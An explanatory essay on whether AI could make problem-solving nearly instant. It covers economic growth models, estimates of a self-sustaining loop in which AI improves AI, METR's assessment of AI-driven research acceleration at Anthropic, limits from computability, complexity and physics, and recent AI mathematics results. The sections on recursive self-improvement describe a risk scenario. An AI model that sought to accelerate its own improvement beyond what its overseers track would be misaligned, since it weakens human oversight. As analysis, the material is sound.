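*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, distinguishes two kinds of growth singularity. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but output is still finite on every date, while in the second, output becomes infinite on a particular date. Only the second kind could bring a solution time down to zero.

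One way to get the second kind is for machines to take over every research task. The number of human researchers grows slowly even when the economy grows fast, but an economy that doubles its output can build twice as many machines, which then find the ideas that raise output further. This works only if ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

The result changes if people still have to do some of the tasks and nothing can replace those tasks. Growth then depends on how fast people improve at them. In later work with Christopher Tonetti, Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links, because a chain can't be stronger than its weakest link. Suppose software makes up 2 percent of the cost of everything an economy produces. If it became free and nothing else changed, the same resources would produce only about 2 percent more.

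This is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy. If machines could do half of all the work at no cost, output could double. At 90 percent it could rise tenfold, and at 99 percent a hundredfold. Because most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, a long period in which AI has little effect on growth is poor evidence that it never will.

Weak links also matter less for problems that skip the physical stages, such as proving a theorem, than for the economy as a whole.

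The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, without assuming that progress becomes infinitely fast. They accept that ideas get harder to find. Their main argument is that once AI systems can do research, the research workforce could grow much faster than the few percent a year typical of human researchers.

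A century of progress in a decade would be ten times the usual pace on average. If every problem benefited equally, one that used to take ten years to solve would take one, which is a huge improvement but far from instant. Someone who thinks weak links limit progress can accept the growth in research labour and still doubt that it would deliver a century of progress in a decade, since the last hundred years of technology also took factories, roads and much trial and error. The two sides mostly disagree about how far a vast number of clever researchers could get around the need for these.

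### Is computing power the bottleneck?

A self-reinforcing loop looks most likely in AI software, because improving a program doesn't require a new factory. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort doubles. If the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then speeds up if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, and slows down if efficiency less than doubles.

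In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period.

The main objection, which emerged from Forethought's interviews, is that experiments need computing power too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments.

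Davidson replies that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that better researchers would choose their experiments more carefully. Nobody has measured well how far good judgement can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that two of them, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to infer it from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but the results were inconclusive. A better test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper substitute, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

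In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its most advanced class of models for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to training runs with those models fell by 59 percent in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that other models took up about 85 percent of what was freed. Researchers evidently already had plenty of other uses for it, as one would expect if computing power were scarce. However, this doesn't show how much faster they would have worked with more computing power.

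Some improvements may also work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the algorithms used to train models improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small training runs and 2.5 for the largest. If better algorithms are useful only in ever larger runs, progress on a fixed number of chips would eventually stall, however clever the AI researchers were.

Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes whose costs add up, and AI is good at improving only one. As the cost of that process approaches zero, the other accounts for nearly all of the total, and further improvements to the first barely reduce it. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. A program that uses chips at 50 percent of their capacity can at most double its efficiency.

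More chips would relieve many of these limits, and AI companies can buy more as better models bring in more revenue. This is a feedback loop too, but it is slower because people have to build power stations and data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How strong does the feedback have to be?

Cunningham and colleagues also try to calculate whether the loop is already strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do. The paper defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute (the computing power used to train a model). This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion,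 which the paper defines as capabilities reaching infinity in a finite time, because an acceleration could sustain itself for two years and then hit a bottleneck.

The calculation has three parts.

1. Algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year, while research inputs have also roughly tripled each year. So tripling the research effort seems to triple efficiency.
2. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, tripling efficiency is worth about 7 points.
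3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must in turn nearly triple the research effort. This works out at roughly 15 percent for every point.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this reckoning, the acceleration would be self-sustaining if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

The actual figure appears to be lower, at about 9 percent per point. When Anthropic released its first coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that it made them four times as productive. The models had gained about 16 points in between, and a 9 percent gain for each point compounds to about a fourfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the effect, so even 9 percent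 may be too high, but they expect the figure to rise as models improve.

The threshold is uncertain. The calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the paper also cites an estimate of ten times. Putting ten into the same formula lowers the threshold from 15 percent to about 7 percent, and the loop would then already be strong enough. Research inputs may also be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs are growing faster but efficiency is not improving any faster, each unit of research produces less progress and the threshold is higher.

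The authors call the calculation rough. In a research note on the paper published by METR (2026), two of them say they see many reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but no overwhelming evidence for any of them. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What AI companies report about their own research

The companies have published many figures on how much AI helps their researchers. Most measure activity, which can rise much faster than progress.

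OpenAI found that in mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the humans'. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Each researcher running experiments was also running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company notes that it had much more computing power by August.

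People still guided much of the work. Someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

Increases in code output are particularly hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that each engineer was merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this implies for research, and a comment on his post applies the logic of Amdahl's law. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work grows in proportion to the amount of code, faster coding alone could at most double their output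 of useful code. An eightfold increase would mean either that AI has sped up the other work too or that much of the extra code is worth less.

Surveys have different problems. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that people find such effects hard to estimate. In one METR experiment, published in 2025, experienced software developers took longer on their tasks when they used AI.

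An open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible shows more directly how AI contributes. According to The Decoder's account of a METR study, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that people had spent about 16 hours on each 1 percent gain, or roughly 5,600 hours in total, which is under three years of one person's work. Most of that time went on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the already highly optimised program and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions.

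### Has AI already doubled the pace?

Anthropic tests for progress more directly, by asking whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, the company said that its internal measures did not show such a doubling and that the model was far from being able to replace its research scientists and engineers.

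Six weeks later, METR published an outside assessment. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. They found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

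METR's overall conclusion is less precise than the benchmark figure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

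Whether 1.9 times passes Anthropic's test depends on how much of the increase AI caused. If AI accounts for two-thirds of the extra 0.9, for instance, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.6 times. At the upper end of the confidence interval, the same share would give 2.2 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is similarly inconclusive about an earlier date, calling it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

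On 9 November Anthropic released a newer model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic again decided that the model did not reach its threshold for accelerating research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could not be confident of this so soon after METR's findings. METR's estimate included a somewhat later internal model, but he considers the two models reasonably close in ability.

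The assessment also updates the 9 percent figure. Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Taken literally, those numbers would meet the 15 percent threshold if the newer model was less than about five ECI points ahead of Mythos 5. But the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews, and research as a whole speeds up less than the researchers do, because part of it is waiting for experiments to run.

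This evidence doesn't settle whether the loop would sustain itself. METR found that growth in training compute had not sped up, not that it had stopped. Anthropic was still adding chips while its progress accelerated, and a self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without more chips. A single rise to about twice the earlier rate of progress also doesn't show that the rate will keep rising, as the hyperbola requires. Von Foerster's curve matched its data for far longer than one year.

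A self-sustaining loop might also do little for most problems. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could become very good at improving AI while gaining much less in other work, because a computer can quickly score an attempt to make a program run faster. They expect gains to come first in areas where answers are easy to verify, such as software and mathematics, and more slowly in messier ones.

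## Which problems stay slow however fast the computer?

AI may improve fastest in mathematics and software, but people can prove that some questions in these fields take a very long time to answer or have no general method of solution. These proofs are about thinking time, and they hold for every computer. Physics also limits how many steps a machine can carry out in a second and how far ahead anyone can predict the weather.

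### The halting problem

A program could check each even number from 4 upwards and stop only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, so if the conjecture is true, the program will run forever. A reliable way to tell whether any given program will stop would therefore settle this conjecture and many others like it.

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. It has no general method of solution. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual short proof:

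1. Suppose that some procedure, H, always decides correctly whether a program stops.
2. Write a program q that takes the text of another program, p, and uses H to find out whether p would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If p would stop, q goes into an endless loop. If p would run forever, q stops at once.
4. Now give q its own text. It stops if it runs forever, and runs forever if it stops. That is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

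In his 1936 paper, Alan Turing proved that there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever print a given symbol. This problem is equivalent to the halting problem, and textbooks usually credit the halting result to the same paper, although the word "halt" does not appear in it. According to Hamkins and Nenu, Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952 and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

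The proof still allows answers in particular cases. For example, a program that prints one word and ends will clearly stop. A faster computer also helps with programs that do stop, because it reaches the end sooner. But a program that has run for a trillion steps may stop at the next one, so waiting never shows that it will run forever. Only a machine that completed infinitely many steps could find that out by running the program. The formula for hyperbolic growth would allow this on its final date.

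The halting problem is solvable in principle for real computers because their memory is finite. A machine with n bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ⁿ different states, so if it is still running after more than 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. But with just 300 bits, 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, and nobody could ever finish checking that many steps.

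### P, NP and exponential time

Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, n, such as the number of digits in a number or cities on a route. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in no more steps than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which, whenever the answer is yes, someone can check a proposed solution that quickly. For example, "Is there a round trip through these 50 cities shorter than 5,000 kilometres?" is in NP because anyone who has such a route can add up the distances.

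Every problem in P is also in NP. Specialists have long believed that the reverse is false, and that some answers are quick to check but slow to find, but they have not been able to prove it. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest round trip is NP-hard.

Trying every candidate solves any NP problem in exponential time, meaning the number of steps grows roughly like 2ⁿ or a similar expression with n in the exponent. The table shows how this limits the benefits of a faster machine, assuming a computer that carries out a billion steps a second and runs for one day.

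| Steps the method needs | Largest input in a day | Largest input on a machine a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| n | 86 trillion | 86 quintillion |
| n² | 9.3 million | 9.3 billion |
| n³ | 44,000 | 4.4 million |
| 2ⁿ | 46 | 66 |

A million is about 2²⁰, so with the exponential method a machine a million times faster can handle inputs only 20 units larger. If computers doubled in speed every two years, the largest manageable input would grow by one unit every two years.

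The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, shows that some solvable problems have no method that is fast for every input. The proof adds a time limit to the halting argument. Program D takes the text of a program p, n characters long, and runs p on that text for up to 2ⁿ steps. If p finishes with a yes, D answers no, and otherwise D answers yes. No program that always finishes within 2ⁿ steps can give the same answers as D, because D gives the opposite answer when its input is that program's own text. D itself needs only somewhat more than 2ⁿ steps, so its problem is solvable.

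Chess is a less artificial example than D. On boards of any size, with no limit on the length of the game, the time needed to work out which side wins with perfect play provably grows exponentially with the size of the board. A computer could still beat the world champion in 1997 because it played on a board of one size and had to find better moves than its opponent, not perfect ones.

### How fast can a physical computer run?

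To carry out a step, a computer has to change from one physical state to a clearly distinguishable one. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest energy, needs at least a time h/4E to make this change, where h is Planck's constant. A system that runs through a long series of distinct states needs at least twice as long per step, on average. One extra joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, therefore adds at most about 3 × 10³³ operations a second.

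In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the faster rate to all the energy in a kilogram of matter, as given by E = mc², and got about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The computer's memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and removing its errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. For a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atom, Lloyd estimated about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

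Even the exploding version could handle only small inputs with a method that takes 2ⁿ steps for an input of size n. In one second, the largest input it could handle would be of size 168. If it had been running since the Big Bang, that limit would have risen only to 227.

The energy bound is less secure than it appears from these figures. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a quantum system that can carry out a computation of any length while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states, because each step changes the state very slightly. The number of steps per second per unit of energy then has no upper limit. Jordan concludes that a real speed limit needs further assumptions about how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals can travel. Physicists still use the simpler bound, as in *Physical complexity and black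 hole quantum computers* (2025), which uses it to cap the number of operations. Lloyd's figure is best treated as an estimate that depends on these further assumptions as well as on energy.

Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computation that erased one bit at each of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would need about a megawatt-hour, roughly what an American household uses in a month. At 2¹⁵⁰ steps, it would need as much energy as the world now uses in thousands of years.

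Under Landauer's principle, erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation with reversible steps, which lose no information and need not release heat. But real machines make errors, and Lloyd points out that correcting them means discarding information, so any practical computer will give off some heat.

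The speed of light matters more in practice. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, a distance of about 20,000 kilometres, and a question and its answer take twice as long. A user would barely notice a single exchange. But if each step of a calculation needed a reply from the other side of the world, a thousand steps would take over two minutes, however fast the computers at each end. Signals are also delayed inside a single machine. While a signal crosses Lloyd's laptop, each of its bits could flip about ten billion times. A large computer therefore has to do most of its work in parallel, and a long chain of steps that depend on one another runs fastest on a small computer.

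Today's computers are still far from these limits, except for the speed of light. The fastest supercomputers fill a large hall and carry out about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second. Even if each operation counts as ten thousand elementary steps, Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter would be 10¹⁸ times faster, a gap of about 60 doublings in speed.

### Chaos and the weather

Some predictions are limited by a lack of measurements rather than a lack of computing power. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer weather simulation using numbers from a printout, which showed three decimal places where the machine had stored six. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two no longer resembled each other. Systems in which small differences grow exponentially like this are called chaotic.

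Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days. To predict one day further ahead with the same accuracy, forecasters would need measurements about 40 percent finer. Twenty more days would require measurements a thousand times finer, everywhere in the atmosphere. Lorenz later argued that the problem is worse, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms. Each improvement in measurement then extends the forecast by less time than the one before, and detailed forecasts reach their limit at about two weeks.

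A faster computer helps only until calculation is no longer the weakest part of the forecast, after which it produces the same wrong forecast sooner. Many chaotic systems still have predictable features. For example, Paris will be warmer in July than in January. People can also act without a forecast. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a remark, which the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to von Neumann, that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Controlling the weather has proved much harder than von Neumann hoped, but a town can build a flood wall without knowing when the next flood will come.

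### The argument that complexity rules out a singularity

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), the technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam uses computational complexity to argue against a sudden singularity. He starts with chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions-fold since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet solving the exact equations is still impractical for anything with more than a few electrons. Even the fastest and crudest approximations take a number of steps proportional to the square of the system's size, so doubling the size quadruples the work.

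Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is also an N² problem. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. That successor could design one only 19 percent more intelligent than itself, and the gains would keep shrinking, so intelligence would level off at double that of the first AI.

The percentages come from taking square roots, first of 2 and then of 1.41. They are right if each generation starts from scratch and has the same fixed time to work. If each generation can build on earlier generations' work, there is no ceiling. Suppose that reaching intelligence I takes I² units of work in total, and that an AI of intelligence I does I units a year. Its intelligence then rises by half a unit every year, indefinitely. Growth still isn't explosive, because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.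 So N² difficulty is enough to prevent a runaway on a fixed supply of computers, but it doesn't stop progress.

The Princeton CITP post on chess reaches a similar result from a different assumption. If the rate of improvement depends only on the logarithm of a machine's intelligence, then intelligence after time T grows like T log T, only slightly faster than linearly. The post calls diminishing returns of this kind very plausible but says nobody can be sure that designing machines is like playing chess.

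Naam has since turned from analogies to measurements. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues had put the shortfall at less than a factor of two. One of Naam's reasons is that, by OpenAI's own record, its models finished only 86 percent of research tasks of under 15 minutes without human help. His follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but helps much less with the hardest ones. Better AI systems could overturn these claims about current ones, but would not change the theorems.

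### Gwern's reply

Gwern, an independent essayist, sets out the general argument from complexity as a chain of premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to difficult classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the inputs are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than the rest.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
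5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five are true, even a very intelligent AI would change little. Gwern considers every one of them questionable or false.

He responds to the first by pointing out that results about difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and people seldom need either. They can accept an answer that is close to the best, use a method that is fast on typical inputs, or allow a tiny chance of error. They can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly does well enough once someone puts barcodes on the floor. Spies who want to read an encrypted message can't use a nearly correct key, but they can steal the correct one instead of computing it.

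The third premise overlooks everything that the theory leaves out on purpose. Complexity classes describe how the work grows, not how long each step takes, so two agents that face the same curve can differ in speed by several orders of magnitude. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, offered the existence of extremely hard mathematical problems as reassurance that people will always have work, and in the same passage mentioned that computers play chess and Go at superhuman levels. As Gwern notes, those games are computationally hard in just the way that was supposed to protect mathematicians. (Mathematicians have had less protection than Myhrvold expected.)

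Small advantages can also matter a great deal. The best chess program of 2016 was still far from perfect play, but by the ratings Gwern uses, it would score about 94 percent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If every game ended in a win or a loss, it would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

These replies are good arguments against the claim that AI will have small effects, but weaker support for the claim that it could solve problems at once. Some problems may have no shortcut, and Gwern gives no general way to tell which ones do. He also grants that complexity theory shows that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent.

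### The shortest route

In route planning, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. For 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible trips, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need nearly two years to try them all. For 25 cities it would need about ten million years, and a machine a million times faster would still need about ten years.

A better method helps far more than the faster machine. In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that stores the best way to cover each group of cities instead of working it out again. Richard Bellman had also found it. The method needs about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities, so the original computer would finish 25 cities in around 20 seconds. But the number of steps still grows exponentially, and 60 cities would take more than 100,000 years.

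Gwern's report that people have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities counts against Naam's argument. They used methods that rule out vast numbers of routes at once, which can fail badly on awkward inputs but work well on many real ones. The 85,900-city solution took more than 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. Approximate solutions are possible for far more cities. By 2007, people had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible, which is less than half a kilometre on a journey of 1,000 kilometres.

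A delivery company can usually treat its routing problem as solved once it has a route within 1 percent of the best, because traffic will disrupt the plan by more than that. A large shipping company might still pay for the last 1 percent, as Gwern observes, because its profits are only a few percent of its revenue. Anyone who needs a proof that no shorter route exists has to do the long calculation.

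Approximation works here partly because going from A to C through B is never shorter than the shortest route from A to C. If the "distances" are arbitrary numbers that break this rule, no fast method can guarantee even a roughly good answer for every list of cities, unless P equals NP. Gwern's reply is therefore right about roads but would be wrong about some problems that are stated in almost the same way.

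Protein structure, one of Naam's examples, turned out similarly. The general problem of working out how a chain of amino acids folds is exponentially hard, but most natural proteins fold quickly and reliably because natural selection has tended to eliminate those that don't. In 2020 the program AlphaFold 2 predicted many of their shapes in minutes or hours, often about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. It did this by learning from well over 100,000 known structures rather than by solving the exact physics. Laboratories had determined those structures over the previous half-century, and the program's running time does not include that work.

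### Zero time and unnoticeable time

Together, these limits refute the strong claim even for problems that consist entirely of thinking. A computation can't take zero time, because it requires physical changes and signals have to cross the machine. The time hierarchy theorem also implies that some solvable problems have no fast, exact solution. This would be true even if P equaled NP, and no future technology can change it.

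The weak claim holds for a wide range of problems. If a problem has a good shortcut and the solver already has the necessary data, nothing in logic or physics prevents an answer within the tenth of a second that people experience as immediate. A dispatcher could have the next day's routes before noticing any delay. But nobody can reliably tell from looking at a new problem whether such a shortcut exists, and finding one may take years of thought.

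## How fast are problems now solved in mathematics and software?

In the past few years, AI systems have found, sometimes within hours, shortcuts and proofs that people had spent decades looking for. The clearest cases are in mathematics and software, where the problem, the candidate answers and often the decisive check are inside a computer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such fields may advance faster than others, a view Cunningham and colleagues share. If near-instant problem-solving is possible anywhere, it should appear in these fields first.

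### The generate-and-check loop

Some of the progress comes from a loop in which a language model proposes answers and another program checks them:

1. Someone writes an evaluator, a program that gives any candidate answer a score or rejects it for breaking the rules.
2. The language model receives some of the best candidates so far and writes a new one.
3. The evaluator scores the new candidate.
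4. The system keeps it if the score is good, discards it otherwise, and goes back to step 2.

The model can be wrong nearly every time because the evaluator discards the failures. The length of each round matters much more than the model's accuracy. A thousand rounds take about 17 hours if the model needs a minute to write each candidate and the evaluator needs a second to score it, but they would take 19 years if each candidate needed a week in a laboratory.

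FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was an early example. One problem it worked on was a larger version of a question about the card game Set. Each card in the game has four features with three possible values each, which makes 81 cards. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The largest collection that contains no set has 20 cards. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496 cards until FunSearch found one with 512.

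Any two cards have exactly one third card that completes a set, so a computer can check the new collection in a fraction of a second by going through its 130,816 pairs and looking for the third card each time. Finding such a collection by trying every possibility would take far longer than the age of the universe.

FunSearch also improved the best proven estimate of how fast these collections grow as features are added, raising the growth factor per feature from 2.2180 to 2.2202. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, calls this the largest improvement in 20 years, which gives some idea of how slow earlier progress had been.

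In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applied a similar loop to a wider range of problems. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers, using 48 separate multiplications. The method taught in schools needs 64, and one that Volker Strassen found in 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve's method also works for complex numbers, and anyone can confirm the result by writing out the algebra. Google DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open problems and reported that it matched the best known answer in about 75 percent and beat it in about 20 percent.

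The loop works best when the evaluator can score partial progress. A collection of 500 cards is better than one of 496, so the model has something to build on. But a proof with a gap may be nearly finished or worthless, and there is no simple score for telling which. Systems that look for proofs therefore spend much of their effort checking their own reasoning. Some also translate proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. DeBardeleben notes that OpenAI has given its agents Lean as a tool, which adds a strict check to the loop.

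### Records for the largest networks

The degree–diameter problem suits the loop well. Suppose an airline wants to serve as many airports as possible, with at most three direct routes from each and at most one change between any two. From any airport, a passenger can reach at most three others directly and at most two more through each of those. The limit is therefore 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 airports, and a network of 10 exists. When more routes or changes are allowed, the largest possible network is usually unknown.

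Volunteers keep a table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of the two limits. According to DeBardeleben, they replaced 192 records in 2026 up to 7 October, in 80 of the 126 cells. That is about one record every 35 hours, but this rate doesn't show how long any one record took to find. The table's older history is incomplete, and DeBardeleben does not claim that AI caused the increase.

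These records are also solutions only in a limited sense, because finding a network of one size doesn't prove that a larger one is impossible. The cells that changed were updated 2.4 times on average, so many of this year's records lasted only months.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* explains that a family may include several proofs of the same discovery, or consequences of it, so the model solved fewer problems than the number of manuscripts suggests.

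OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. Counting each of the 372 families as one solved problem gives an estimated yield of about 9 percent. The true yield may be higher. A family could settle more than one problem, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems that were left out.

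Some of the claims concern famous questions. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all have real part ½. One manuscript claims that none has a real part above ⅞, which is much weaker than the hypothesis, but nobody had previously excluded a strip of any fixed width. Another claims a faster method for multiplying very large matrices, in which doubling the size multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody has yet found a case in which the method is faster in practice.

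OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. This figure measures computing rather than waiting time, and it covers only published results, leaving out the thousands of problems on which the model made no progress. The average may also be a poor guide to the most famous results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the work on the Riemann hypothesis was one of a few exceptions to the fixed procedure that produced most of the other results.

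Outsiders can't examine more closely how long the problems took, because OpenAI released neither its prompts nor the computing time for individual problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results.

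### How many of the results have held up?

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some to repair a proof and one to correct a citation.

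About 42 percent of the main results had one in October, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure on 29 November. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 results. Counting only those would put the yield at about 4 percent of the problems posed. Sutherland expects most of the remaining proofs to be correct or fixable, but expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

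Independent readers have covered only small parts of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field of number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The three withdrawals, 0.4 percent of the manuscripts, are a poor guide to the error rate because the errors behind them turned up in one day, when hardly anyone had read the rest.

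### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can happen.

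Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. That is a little over four days for a problem that people had worked on for about 90 years. But OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents, which would add up to about a hundred years of work if they had all worked for the full 88 hours.

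Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing to find a solution. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. If the allegation were true, the 88 hours would not include an important part of the thinking.

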